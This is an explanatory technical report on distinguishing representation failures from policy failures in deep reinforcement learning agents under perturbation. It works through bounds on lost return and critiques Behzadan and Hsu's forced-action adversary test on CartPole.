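# Telling fragile representations from fragile policies in deep reinforcement learning

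## Two ways a trained agent can fail under perturbation

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The resulting agents often do very well under their training conditions but badly when something changes, for example when a sensor picks up noise, a robot carries a heavier load, or an attacker edits the camera image. This failure can have two causes, and a lower score is the only visible symptom of either. The network may no longer form a correct internal description of its situation. Or the description may be correct but the network still picks bad actions, because it never learned to act in such a situation or because its usual actions no longer have their usual effects.

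Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, objected that research on attacks had not distinguished between two causes of failure. Most of that research used adversarial examples, which are small input changes that an attacker computes to mislead the network. Behzadan and Hsu wanted to separate "limitation in representation learning from sensitivity of policies to state transition dynamics", and they proposed a partial test that forces actions on the agent.

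### CartPole and the basic terms

The standard small example is CartPole. A pole stands hinged on a cart, the cart slides along a track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the usual implementation, four numbers describe the situation at any moment: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The agent has two actions, a push to the left and a push to the right, both of fixed force. It earns one point per step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so 500 points is the maximum. (An older version stops at 200.)

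Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In CartPole, the four numbers are the state and the laws of motion are the transition rule. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s.

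The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. Training usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Behzadan and Hsu trained their CartPole agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. Published CartPole scores are normally undiscounted point totals.

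An observation is the information an agent receives about the state, and it may be incomplete. In ordinary CartPole, the agent observes the whole state because it receives all four numbers that describe it. An agent that works from a camera receives less, since a single frame shows where the cart and pole are but not how fast they are moving. Designers often make up for such gaps by giving the agent the last few observations together (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

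### Encoder and head

Echchahed and Castro describe the network as two functions applied in sequence. An encoder φ turns the observation o into a list of numbers x = φ(o), called the features or the representation. The rest of the network, which this report calls the *head*, turns those features into action probabilities or action values (estimates of the return that would follow each action).

A trained network has no marked boundary between the encoder and the policy head. *Policy Networks*, a page in the manual of the common training library Stable Baselines3, splits every agent into a "features extractor" and a fully connected network that follows it. For images, the extractor is a convolutional network, and with several algorithms only one linear layer follows, so nearly the whole agent is encoder. For CartPole, the extractor just flattens the four input numbers into a vector, and two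 layers of 64 units follow, so nearly the whole agent is head. On that division, an ordinary CartPole agent cannot have a faulty encoder, though it can receive a false observation. An experimenter who counts the first 64-unit layer as part of the encoder may reach a different verdict on the same weights.

In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal in a small image-based maze. They then froze the layers up to a chosen point and trained a new value function on top for a different goal. Suitably trained features beat learning from scratch when the new value function was nonlinear, but the researchers could not get a benefit with a linear one, despite trying hard. Any assessment of an encoder should therefore specify the layer where it ends and the kind of head trained on it.

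### What can change around the agent

An *observation perturbation* changes what the agent receives but not the true state or the transition rule. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as an adversary ν that replaces the state s with ν(s) in the agent's input. The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. Suppose the pole leans three degrees to the right and the sensor reports three degrees to the left. The agent pushes the cart left, when a push to the right would have brought it back under the pole, and the pole falls faster.

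A *dynamics shift*, such as a longer pole or a heavier cart, changes the transition rule, so the same push in the same state leads to a different result. *AdaRL* (2021) includes both kinds of change in one image-based CartPole, altering gravity or cart mass for one and adding random noise to the image for the other. Under altered gravity or mass, each image looks exactly like the originals, so an agent could detect the change only from how the cart and pole move over several frames. The changes can be large. In *Network Randomization* (2019), agents trained only at CartPole's default settings were tested with pole lengths of 0.05 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 1.0, where the default is 0.5, and with unfamiliar push forces and masses.

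*State-distribution shift* is a change in which states the agent visits, whatever the cause. The cleanest example in CartPole is a change to the cart's starting position. Gymnasium draws all four starting values between −0.05 and 0.05, and the user can widen those bounds. If the cart starts at 1.5, the agent may face an unfamiliar position on its first step, even though its sensors are accurate and the physics is unchanged. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a similar case, in which an agent trained from almost motionless starts near the middle of a platform running from −2.4 to 2.4 and then faced larger platforms, where the cart could reach positions that were impossible in training. This case is a little less clean because moving the platform's edge also changes when the episode ends.

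State-distribution shift often follows from one of the other changes. A false observation leads the agent to push differently, and a longer pole responds differently to the same push. Either way, the agent visits different states than before. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) therefore count a change in starting states as a source of shift but later changes in visited states as consequences.

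### Three kinds of lost return

The part of the agent that failed can be identified by what restores the lost return. *Representation failure* is lost return that comes back when the experimenter supplies correct features to the unchanged head. *Policy failure* is lost return that correct features do not restore but retraining the head does. The *task limit* is lost return that even an agent trained for the perturbed environment cannot recover.

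Some invented numbers may help. An agent scores 500 in ordinary CartPole and 200 under some perturbation, so it has lost 300 points. With correct features and the same head it scores 320. With correct features and a retrained head it scores 450, which is also what a new agent reaches after training in the perturbed environment from the start. The loss then divides as

300 = 120 (representation failure) + 130 (policy failure) + 50 (task limit).

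Some lost points fit the definitions of both representation failure and the task limit. For example, if heavy noise makes the pole's angle unreadable, correct features from the simulator would recover points that no agent restricted to the noisy sensor could earn. It therefore makes sense to first train a new agent on the noisy sensor, and to attribute to the original encoder only the points this agent recovers.

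When an adversary chooses the perturbation, any figure for the task limit depends on which agent the experimenter trained for comparison and on the starting states over which scores are averaged. Zhang and colleagues give a toy environment with three states in which the policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary swaps the observations, while a random policy is unaffected and still gets some. They also prove that, against the strongest adversary, there may be no policy that is best in every state, because doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another.

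### The source of the shift and the location of the fault

Knowing what changed in the environment is not enough to determine which part of the agent failed.

Suppose an agent trained to play CartPole from images is tested with a longer pole. The same push now turns the pole less, so the cart has to travel further to make the same correction and may end up near the edge of the track. If training rarely took the cart there, the encoder may produce features that fit a cart near the middle, and the head then chooses a push suited to that position. This is a representation failure even though a change in dynamics caused it, because correct features would restore performance. Alternatively, the encoder may locate the cart and pole correctly while the head still pushes as it would for the shorter pole, in which case better features will not help.

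An observation perturbation can also cause the head to fail later. If an attacker falsifies the sensor readings for five steps and then stops, the observations are true again, but the pole is now swinging fast at an angle rarely seen in training, and the head may not choose actions that recover it. Substituting correct features from the first step onward would have prevented this, but substituting them only from the sixth step would not, so an experimenter has to state when the substitution starts.

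There is some direct evidence that the same shift can cause very different amounts of damage depending on how the agent describes its surroundings. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports navigation experiments in a four-room environment where the whole map moved to new coordinates but the layout, obstacles, effects of actions and rewards stayed the same. Agents that received their position and direction grew increasingly sensitive as the map moved, while those that received distances held up considerably better. The experimenters designed these descriptions by hand, so the result is more about the form of the input than about learned encoders, but a learned encoder that relied on absolute position would presumably have the same weakness.

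Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the encoder to handle a shift in dynamics. They added noise to its output and penalised the features for carrying information about the observation, with the penalty weighted by β, so that the network would drop whatever the task did not need. Training covered pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and push forces from 7 to 13. An ordinary agent did well in this range but failed at pole lengths outside it. The agent with the penalty coped with almost all test settings, and with a well-chosen β it scored above 195 out of 200 even with poles of length 6.8 and pushes of force 160. The number of test settings the agent could handle rose as β increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and dropped sharply beyond that.

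The experiment does not establish that the ordinary agent's fault lay in its encoder, because Lu and colleagues trained the encoder and head together, so the head changed as well. They call this joint training a "chicken and egg" problem, because a good policy needs a meaningful representation and the representation depends on the policy. Running the ordinary agent's old head on correct features would show whether the encoder was at fault.

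### Why the diagnosis matters

The distinction matters in practice because the two failures have different repairs. The natural repair for a representation failure is a better encoder. Echchahed and Castro sort the available methods into six families. One family, data augmentation, trains on altered copies of the observations so that the features stop depending on irrelevant details. Another adds side tasks, such as extra predictions, that shape the features while the agent learns its main task.

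A policy failure calls for broader experience or a policy that tolerates changed dynamics. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes the drawbacks of three options. Domain randomization trains the agent on many sampled versions of the environment, but too wide a range can make it unlearn useful behaviour, because different versions may require opposite actions. Robust reinforcement learning prepares for the worst case and tends to produce cautious agents with lower average scores. The third option gives the agent the changed quantity, such as pole length, as an extra input, which assumes that someone can measure it. None of these methods helps much when camera noise corrupts the agent's features. There is also little reason to expect extra training on noisy images to teach a head how a long pole swings.

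Training can broaden an agent's experience without taking it to more states. Mráz and Biedenkapp varied the pole length during each training episode, then tested the agents at 16 fixed lengths, some inside the training range and some outside. Among agents that never received the length as an input, the best of these schedules reached a typical score of 462.9, against 410.0 for agents whose pole length stayed fixed within each episode. Mráz and Biedenkapp also found that the varying schedules improved generalization without widening the set of states the agents visited. A plausible explanation is that the agents benefited from encountering familiar states under many different dynamics. If so, training that only sent the agent to more states could miss this benefit.

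## How a perturbation turns into lost reward

If an attacker alters the camera image in CartPole, the disturbance passes from the image to the features, then to the action, the next state and finally the return. A dynamics shift enters this chain later, between the action and the next state, but it then affects every observation that follows.

Each step in the chain can amplify or damp the perturbation. Researchers have proved upper bounds for most of these steps. The bounds show what the lost return depends on and why the size of the loss is not enough to locate the fault.

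### From the observation to the network's output

A Lipschitz constant measures how far a function can stretch a difference between two inputs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, give the usual definition: a function has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between two outputs never exceeds L times the distance between the inputs. If the encoder φ has constant L₁ and the head h has constant L₂, then

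‖h(φ(o′)) − h(φ(o))‖ ≤ L₂·‖φ(o′) − φ(o)‖ ≤ L₁·L₂·‖o′ − o‖.

The output here is a list of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. If L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 3, a perturbation of size 0.01 changes the features by at most 0.02 and the scores by at most 0.06.

We can't tell which part of the network is at fault by checking which of the two constants is larger. Suppose we multiply every feature by 10 and divide the head's incoming weights by 10. The new network has very different constants, but it computes exactly the same scores for every observation, so it fails under the same perturbations.

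| Version of the same agent | Encoder constant | Head constant | Largest feature shift | Largest score shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Features multiplied by 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Features divided by 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

How far the features move depends on their scale, which is a problem for any diagnosis that relies on that distance. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that train on clean images and then face distractors such as a new background. One term of its bound on the lost return is proportional to the head's Lipschitz constant times the largest feature shift, and the paper concludes that reducing the feature shift matters most. But dividing all features by 10 and rescaling the head to compensate reduces the shift tenfold and raises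 the head's constant tenfold, while the agent behaves exactly as before.

A feature shift means more when it is divided by the typical distance between the features of ordinary states, because any factor common to all the features then cancels. The normalized shift still doesn't show whether the head uses the features that moved. For example, an encoder might have two features, one equal to the pole's angle and the other to ten times the background brightness, with a head that uses only the angle. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is 10 and the head's is 1, so their product is 10. But the constant of the whole network is 1, because the head ignores the brightness feature, which the encoder amplifies most.

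Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, extend the product to every layer of the network and prove that deleting weights (pruning) can only lower their upper bound on the return lost to an attack. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and the actual sensitivity can rise while the bound falls. For example, suppose one feature equals the pole's angle plus some noise, another equals the noise alone, and the head subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. Deleting the weight on the pure-noise feature lowers the product of the layer constants but lets the noise reach the output.

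### From the output to the action

A perturbation can change an agent's value estimates without changing its action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value acts differently only when a different action becomes the highest. If the two pushes in CartPole have estimated values of 50 and 49, a perturbation that moves each value by at most 0.4 cannot change the agent's choice, but with values of 50 and 49.9 the same perturbation could reverse the push. Zhang and colleagues use this property to certify that no allowed perturbation can change the action in a given state.

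An agent that draws its action at random responds more gradually. With two actions, the probability of a left push changes by at most 0.25 per unit change in the difference between the two scores. In the example above, each score moves by at most 0.06, so the difference moves by at most 0.12 and the probability by at most 0.03. If the agent already chose its push with 99% probability, that probability moves by only about 0.001.

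The usual measure of such a change is the total-variation distance, or TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. With two actions, it is simply the change in the probability of either one. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on lost return in terms of this distance:

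V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is the same quantity under the strongest allowed attack. The maximum covers all states s and all observations ŝ that the attacker may substitute for s. Zhang and colleagues give the constant as α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·max|R|, where max|R| is the largest absolute reward.

This constant is slightly too small. The proof relies on an inequality from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that compares the returns of any two policies. In the original inequality, the term for immediate rewards carries a factor of 1/(1−γ), which the later proof omits. Restoring it gives

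α = 2·max|R|/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99 with rewards of at most 1, the correction only raises α from 19,802 to 20,000. At lower discount factors, the published formula can understate the maximum loss. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it takes a safe action. The unsafe action gives −1, as does every step after it. If an attack raises the probability of the unsafe action from 0 to 0.1, the agent's expected return falls by 0.73, from 2 to about 1.27. The published formula gives an upper bound of 0.6 on this loss, and the corrected one gives 0.8. Pedley and colleagues also use the uncorrected constant.

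Neither version of the bound is very useful for predicting a score. A CartPole agent with γ = 0.99 can earn a discounted return of at most 100, but a change of 0.03 in its action probabilities gives a bound of 600 on the lost return. Once the probabilities change by more than 0.005, the bound exceeds the maximum return and is no longer informative.

The bound shows that a perturbation affects reward only through the action probabilities. Features can change enormously without any loss of reward if those probabilities stay the same. A given change in the probabilities yields the same bound whether the encoder or the head amplified the perturbation.

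The lost reward also depends on where the action changes. Pedley and colleagues give a second version of the bound that averages over the states the unperturbed agent visits, so sensitivity in a rarely visited state adds little to the bound. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open terrain, where neighbouring states have similar futures, an attacker can remove nearly all the information in the observation and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible even for an agent with unlimited training. The contrast is milder in CartPole, where the agent can correct a wrong push when the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly, but not when it is tilted 11 degrees and falling.

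*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes weakness caused by an unsmooth network from weakness caused by the environment's dynamics. In its example, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one, and the wide bridge may be the better choice in fog. A policy that switches to the wide bridge would lose less return even though the agent sees no better.

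### From changed transitions to lost return

The simulation lemma is the standard result for bounding the reward lost when the transition rule changes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Researchers mostly use it to bound the reward lost to errors in a learned model of the environment, but it applies equally well to a trained agent whose environment changes.

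Assume that the policy and the rewards stay the same, and that each reward depends on the state and action and lies between 0 and Rmax. Let TV now be the largest total-variation distance, over all states and actions, between the old transition probabilities P and the new ones P̂. Let V and V̂ be the agent's values in the old and new environments, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. The immediate reward is the same in both environments, so the gap comes entirely from what happens next:

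V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·Σ(P − P̂)·V + γ·ΣP̂·(V − V̂).

The sums run over next states and average over the agent's actions. The term with P − P̂ is the cost of landing in different states. At most a fraction TV of the probability moves, and moving it from the best state to the worst costs at most Rmax/(1−γ) per unit. The term with V − V̂ is the gap that remains from the next state onward, which cannot exceed D. Therefore

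D ≤ γ·TV·Rmax/(1−γ) + γ·D,

and solving for D gives

D ≤ γ·Rmax·TV/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a single wrong action can affect all later rewards, and the other appears because the policy can take a wrong action at any step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that this derivation counts some of the damage repeatedly. It charges for another shift of size TV at every step, even for probability that has already moved. They instead tracked the overlap between the state distributions in the two environments, which shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − TV per step. With TV = 0.01, at least 37% of the overlap survives 100 steps. When the rewards are unchanged, this gives the bound

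D ≤ Rmax/(1−γ) − Rmax/(1−γ(1−TV)).

For TV = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the two bounds are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |

The same 1% change in the transitions can thus reduce the return by about a twelfth when the agent values mainly the next few steps, and by about half when it looks a hundred steps ahead. Lobel and Parr show that their bound is exact by constructing a case that reaches it. In the original environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the changed environment, it slips with probability 0.01 per step into a state where it never receives reward again. A fallen pole in CartPole is much like that second state, and an agent with a 1% chance of dropping the pole at each step would average about 99 points out of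 500.

Neither bound distinguishes policy failure from the task limit, because the loss is the same whether or not an available action would have prevented the slip.

### When small physical errors grow

Total variation is a poor measure of a small change in CartPole's physics. CartPole is deterministic, so a given state and push lead to exactly one next state. A slightly longer pole leads to a slightly different next state, so the old and new next-state distributions don't overlap. The total variation between them is then 1 however small the change, and the simulation lemma gives no useful bound on the lost reward.

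Lyu and colleagues measure the distance between states instead. Let Lₛ be the most by which the dynamics can stretch a difference in state, and Lₐ the most by which they can stretch a difference in action. The gap between two trajectories then grows each step by a factor of at most

k = Lₛ + Lₐ·L₂·L₁.

If the changed dynamics also displace the next state by up to ζ at every step, the gap after t steps is at most ζ(1 + k + … + kᵗ⁻¹). With ζ = 0.01, the gap never exceeds 0.1 if k = 0.9, but it could reach 11.6 after 50 steps if k = 1.1.

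The formula for k treats every response to the state as a source of error, even the responses that keep the pole up. In a simple system, for example, the next state might be the action plus 1.1 times the current state. An agent that does nothing has k = 1.1, and its errors grow by 10% per step. An agent whose action is −0.3 times the state has a worse k of 1.4, but its errors shrink by 20% per step. Making a network less sensitive to its input may therefore improve the bound but make control worse.

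Lyu and colleagues' method for isolating a distractor's effect can also miss lost reward. It compares the rewards of the original and altered actions along the same sequence of states. In CartPole, each step earns one point whichever way the agent pushes, so this comparison would show no loss even for an attack that makes the agent drop the pole. Measuring that damage requires *closed-loop* evaluation, in which the agent's actions determine its later observations and errors can accumulate.

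### Forced actions and false observations as dynamics shifts

Suppose an experimenter replaces the agent's chosen action a with another action b, with probability p. From the agent's point of view, choosing a now leads to the next state with probability

P̃(s′|s, a) = (1 − p)·P(s′|s, a) + p·P(s′|s, b).

The new rule differs from the original by p·[P(s′|s, b) − P(s′|s, a)]. Total variation distance is at most 1, so the two rules are at most p apart. Forced actions are therefore a kind of dynamics shift, and the simulation lemma applies with TV ≤ p. Forcing 1% of actions at γ = 0.99 gives the same bound as before, a loss of at most 99 out of a possible 100.

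In CartPole, left and right pushes always lead to different states, so forcing the opposite push with probability p gives a distance of exactly p. Forcing a random push with the same probability gives p/2, because half of the random pushes match the agent's own choice. In tasks where the reward depends on the executed action, the bound needs an extra term of up to p·Rmax/(1−γ).

An observation attack has the same outward effect. If the attacker shows the agent ν(s) when the true state is s, the next state follows the probabilities

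P_attack(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s))·P(s′|s, a).

Suppose the false observation lowers the probability of a left push from 0.9 to 0.8. The cart and pole would move in exactly the same way if the agent saw the true state but an experimenter reversed one in nine of its left pushes, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the movement.

To tell forced actions from an observation attack, the experimenter has to record what the agent observed, which action it chose and which action took effect. When actions are forced, the chosen and executed actions sometimes differ. Under an observation attack they always match, but the agent would have chosen differently if it had received the true observation. Forced actions are useful for diagnosis because they disturb the agent's path without falsifying what it observes.

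Chen and colleagues used the connection in the other direction, disturbing states during training to prepare agents for uncertain dynamics. For each next state, their method searches a small surrounding region for the state with the lowest estimated value, and the agent learns from that estimate. This is equivalent to preparing for the worst dynamics within a set limit if the dynamics are deterministic, but it may not be if they are random.

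Across 121 versions of CartPole, with mass and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times normal, agents trained with this search scored higher than a standard agent at the three lightest masses and about the same elsewhere. So we can't infer much about which kind of change a training method will help with from the fact that it disturbs states rather than physics.

### Lost and displaced information

Suppose the encoder in CartPole normally produces a feature equal to the pole's angle θ, with positive values for a lean to the right. Under new lighting it produces |θ| instead. Left and right leans of the same size now have the same feature value, and no head that works only from the current features can tell them apart. That information is *lost*. (A head with memory might recover some of it from earlier steps.)

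Now suppose the new lighting makes the encoder produce −θ. The unchanged head treats every lean as a lean the other way, so the agent may drop the pole just as quickly. But each angle still has its own feature value, so the information is *displaced*, and a retrained head could use it by reversing its response.

Losing information does harm only when it merges states that need different actions. A toy environment from Zhang and colleagues illustrates this. It has three states, labelled here X, Y and Z. The rewarded action is action 2 in X and action 1 in Y and Z, and an agent that always chooses correctly has a value of 100 from every state.

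Suppose a faulty encoder gives X the features of Y and gives both Y and Z the features of X. The unchanged head always chooses the wrong action and earns 0. A retrained head can earn 100 again by swapping its two responses, because the merged states Y and Z both need action 1. If the encoder instead gives all three states the same features, no head without memory can earn 100 from every state. Always choosing action 1 earns 100 from Y or Z but nothing from X, and choosing at random earns 50 from each.

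The recovery to 100 assumes that the fault stays the same while the head retrains. An adversary that could choose a new relabelling after retraining would bring the swapped head back to 0.

A failed attempt to retrain a head does not prove that the representation has lost information. A head that is too simple, like the linear one in the maze experiments of Wang and colleagues, or that is trained on too little data, may be unable to use information that is still present.

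When information is displaced, it is unclear which part of the network to blame, because repairing either part restores the lost reward. Suppose the agent scores 500 in normal lighting and 40 when the encoder produces −θ. Supplying the correct θ to the unchanged head brings the score back to 500, and so does retraining the head on −θ. Each repair recovers all 460 lost points, so the two recoveries add up to 920, twice the actual loss. An experimenter who tries correct features first will attribute the whole loss to the representation, as the definition of representation failure requires, but one who retrains the head first could just as easily attribute it to the head.

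In CartPole, θ is no better a feature than −θ, and θ is correct only because the existing head learned to use it. The fault is a mismatch between the representation and the head, and changing either one can remove it.

The ambiguity mostly disappears if the agent has to work in both lighting conditions. A feature value of 3 then means a right lean in one and a left lean in the other. Unless another feature indicates the lighting, no memoryless head can respond correctly in both, so the encoder has to change.

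## Forcing actions to bypass perception

An attacker who wants a CartPole agent to push the wrong way normally has to find a change to its observation that produces that push. Whether a small enough change exists depends on both the encoder and the head. In Behzadan and Hsu's test, the adversary instead picks an action and the agent takes it with certainty, so the lost return doesn't depend on how easily false observations mislead the network. It comes only from what happens after a wrong action. Since a forced action amounts to a dynamics shift, they treated the result as a measure of the policy's sensitivity to state transitions, separate from any weakness in the representation.

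Behzadan and Hsu presented the test in a workshop paper at the SAFECOMP conference in September 2019 and used CartPole as the only environment.

### Regret, budget, resilience and robustness

*Adversarial regret* is the return of the undisturbed agent minus the return of the disturbed agent, up to some time T:

regret(T) = R_nominal(T) − R_perturbed(T).

If an agent scores 500 when left alone and 9 under attack, the regret is 491.

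The *adversarial budget* can cap the number of features the attacker may alter in an observation, cap the number of observations it may alter, set the probability of altering each observation, or combine these limits. In the CartPole experiments, the attacker never alters observations, so only the number of interventions matters.

*Test-time resilience* is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the largest possible regret. *Test-time robustness* is the largest regret that an adversary can cause with at most δmax perturbations. "Test-time" means that the target agent has finished learning and cannot adapt. In an earlier study, Behzadan and Munir (2017) also attacked agents during training and found that the agents could adjust to intermittent attacks.

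### How the adversary learns

The adversary is a reinforcement learning agent. At each step it receives the current state and the action the target is about to take, and it either leaves that action alone or forces another one. When every intervention costs the same, Behzadan and Hsu let it force only the action with the lowest value under the target's value function. If the target has no accessible value function, the experimenter first approximates one by training a copy to imitate the target.

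For resilience, the adversary earns 0 when it leaves the action alone and −c when it forces one. At the end of the episode it also receives the maximum score minus the target's actual score. In CartPole the maximum is 500 and the experiments set c = 1, so an episode of L steps with k forced actions gives the adversary a total, before discounting, of

500 − L − k.

An extra step therefore lowers the adversary's reward as much as an extra forced action does. Suppose one adversary drops the pole at step 9 with seven forced actions, and another needs only five but takes 38 steps. The first gets a reward of 484 and the second 457. Training thus favors a quick fall, which often isn't the one that needs the fewest forced actions.

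The rule for robustness adds the budget, δmax. Each forced action within the budget subtracts c from the adversary's reward, and each one beyond it subtracts c·δmax. With c = 1 and δmax = 5, the sixth forced action subtracts 5 points instead of 1. The adversary can still exceed the budget, and the larger penalty is small compared with the reward for dropping the pole. An adversary that forces nine pushes and ends the episode at step 9 causes a regret of 491 and receives penalties of 5 + 4 × 5 = 25 points, which leaves a reward of 466. One that keeps to five pushes and causes a regret of 224 receives only 219, so it should exceed the budget to increase its reward.

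Training ends once the regret has reached its maximum and the average number of forced actions has stayed roughly stable for 200 episodes. The experimenter then runs the trained adversary in test episodes and averages the results.

Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that this procedure may not find the best adversary, and they describe the result as a "loose lower bound" on resilience. That description is doubtful, because the measured count can be higher or lower than the number of interventions a real attacker needs. A real attacker sometimes fails to induce the action it wants, so it may need more interventions than the best forcing adversary. But a poorly trained forcing adversary also uses more than the best one. If the best needs six and the trained one uses eight, a skilled real attacker might need seven.

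### The CartPole results

Behzadan and Hsu tested three common kinds of agent. DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest value. A2C and PPO2 learn action probabilities directly and also estimate how good each state is. The adversary was always a DQN agent. The episode lengths below assume that each target scores 500 without the adversary.

| Target | Forced actions, end of training | Forced actions, test | Regret, test | Implied episode length | Regret with five forced actions |
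|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.13 | 6.95 | 491.15 | 8.9 steps | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.49 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 9.5 steps | 268.2 |
| A2C | 7.69 | 8.71 | 488.16 | 11.8 steps | 224 |

The researchers concluded that DQN was the least resilient and least robust of the three algorithms and A2C the most. With a budget of ten forced actions, each adversary settled on about as many as it had used in the resilience runs, as expected when seven or eight are enough.

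The small differences in the resilience counts don't support a ranking of algorithms. Behzadan and Hsu mention fixing the random seed for reproducibility, but they report one set of figures per algorithm, with no repeated training runs and no measure of spread. The gap of 0.77 between DQN and PPO2 could be due to chance in training the agents or adversaries. The targets also received very different amounts of training: 100,000 steps for DQN, 500,000 for A2C and a million for PPO2.

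The differences with five forced actions are much larger, but those regrets come from the training curves, at the point where the adversary was using about five actions. Behzadan and Hsu report no separate test runs for them. Since the reward rule favours going over the budget, an adversary that had settled at five actions had probably not found its best strategy.

### How much of the count is physics

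CartPole's physics largely explains the resilience counts. In the usual implementation, each push is 10 newtons and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. If the pole starts upright and still and every push goes the same way, it passes 12 degrees on the ninth step. If it starts with a slight lean or some rotation, pushing repeatedly in the better of the two directions tips it past 12 degrees in nine steps or fewer. An adversary that forces every push can therefore make any agent, however good, fail within nine steps.

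The measured episodes against DQN and PPO2 were about that short. The adversaries forced seven or eight pushes and left about two to the agent, presumably because the agent was already pushing in the direction the adversary would have forced. So the resilience count is roughly the number of steps in the fastest possible fall on which the agent would have resisted. It is a poor measure of how well an agent recovers from a disturbance, because the agent hardly gets a chance to recover.

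The A2C result is odder, because its adversary did worse than a simple rule would. The adversary used 8.71 forced actions over 11.8 steps and earned an average reward of about 479, while forcing every push in the better direction would earn at least 482. A2C's first place in the test may therefore reflect a weak adversary. At the end of training, its adversary had needed only 7.69 forced actions, and regret was as high as for the other agents.

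Behzadan and Hsu also plotted when the adversaries intervened, and found that most forced actions came in the first steps of the episode. They considered this notable because, they wrote, earlier work assumed that attacks near the terminal state are the most effective. But when an episode lasts nine steps and the adversary forces at least three quarters of them, nearly every intervention has to be early. The earlier work, *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), also doesn't make that assumption. Its attack came whenever the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst, which in the video game Pong happens when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Across five Atari games, this attack altered about a quarter of the frames and did as much damage as altering every frame.

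### What the test leaves mixed together

Forced actions rule out representation failures caused by an attacker's false observations, but not all representation failures. Forced pushes, like a longer pole, can take an image-based agent into unfamiliar states, where its encoder may fail even though the images are accurate.

Behzadan and Hsu also never attacked the real observations of the same agents. Their experiments therefore give no estimate of how much return the agents would lose through misled perception, so the forced-action regret can't be compared with that loss. The test is better described as leaving out deception than as separating two causes.

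The forced-action regret also combines the policy's failures with losses that no policy could avoid. This can be a serious problem, as in the resilience runs, where no controller could have survived nine forced pushes.

### The target's own idea of the worst action

The adversary uses the target's learned values to choose which action to force. With two actions this makes little difference, because the only alternative to a left push is a right push. It may matter for A2C and PPO2, however, because Behzadan and Hsu computed action values from these agents' estimates of the next state, and those values can disagree with the action the agent prefers. The lowest-valued push may then be the one the agent was about to make. The paper's definition of the adversary's options excludes that case, but the reward algorithm as printed takes the lowest value over all actions. An adversary could then be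 penalized for an intervention that changes nothing, which would make the target look more resilient.

The problem is more serious when the agent has many actions to choose from. Value estimates are often poor for actions the agent rarely tried, so the action with the lowest estimate may be fairly harmless. Even accurate values can mislead the adversary, because they are based on the agent acting normally from the next step onward.

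Suppose an agent on a cliff path has three actions, with values of 50, 40 and 30. Forcing the third loses the agent 20 points but leaves it safe. Forcing the second takes it to the cliff's edge. The agent would normally step back from there and lose only 10 points, but another forced action would end the episode with no points. The best attack therefore starts by forcing the second action. An adversary that may only force the lowest-valued action always picks the third, so it never gets the agent to the edge.

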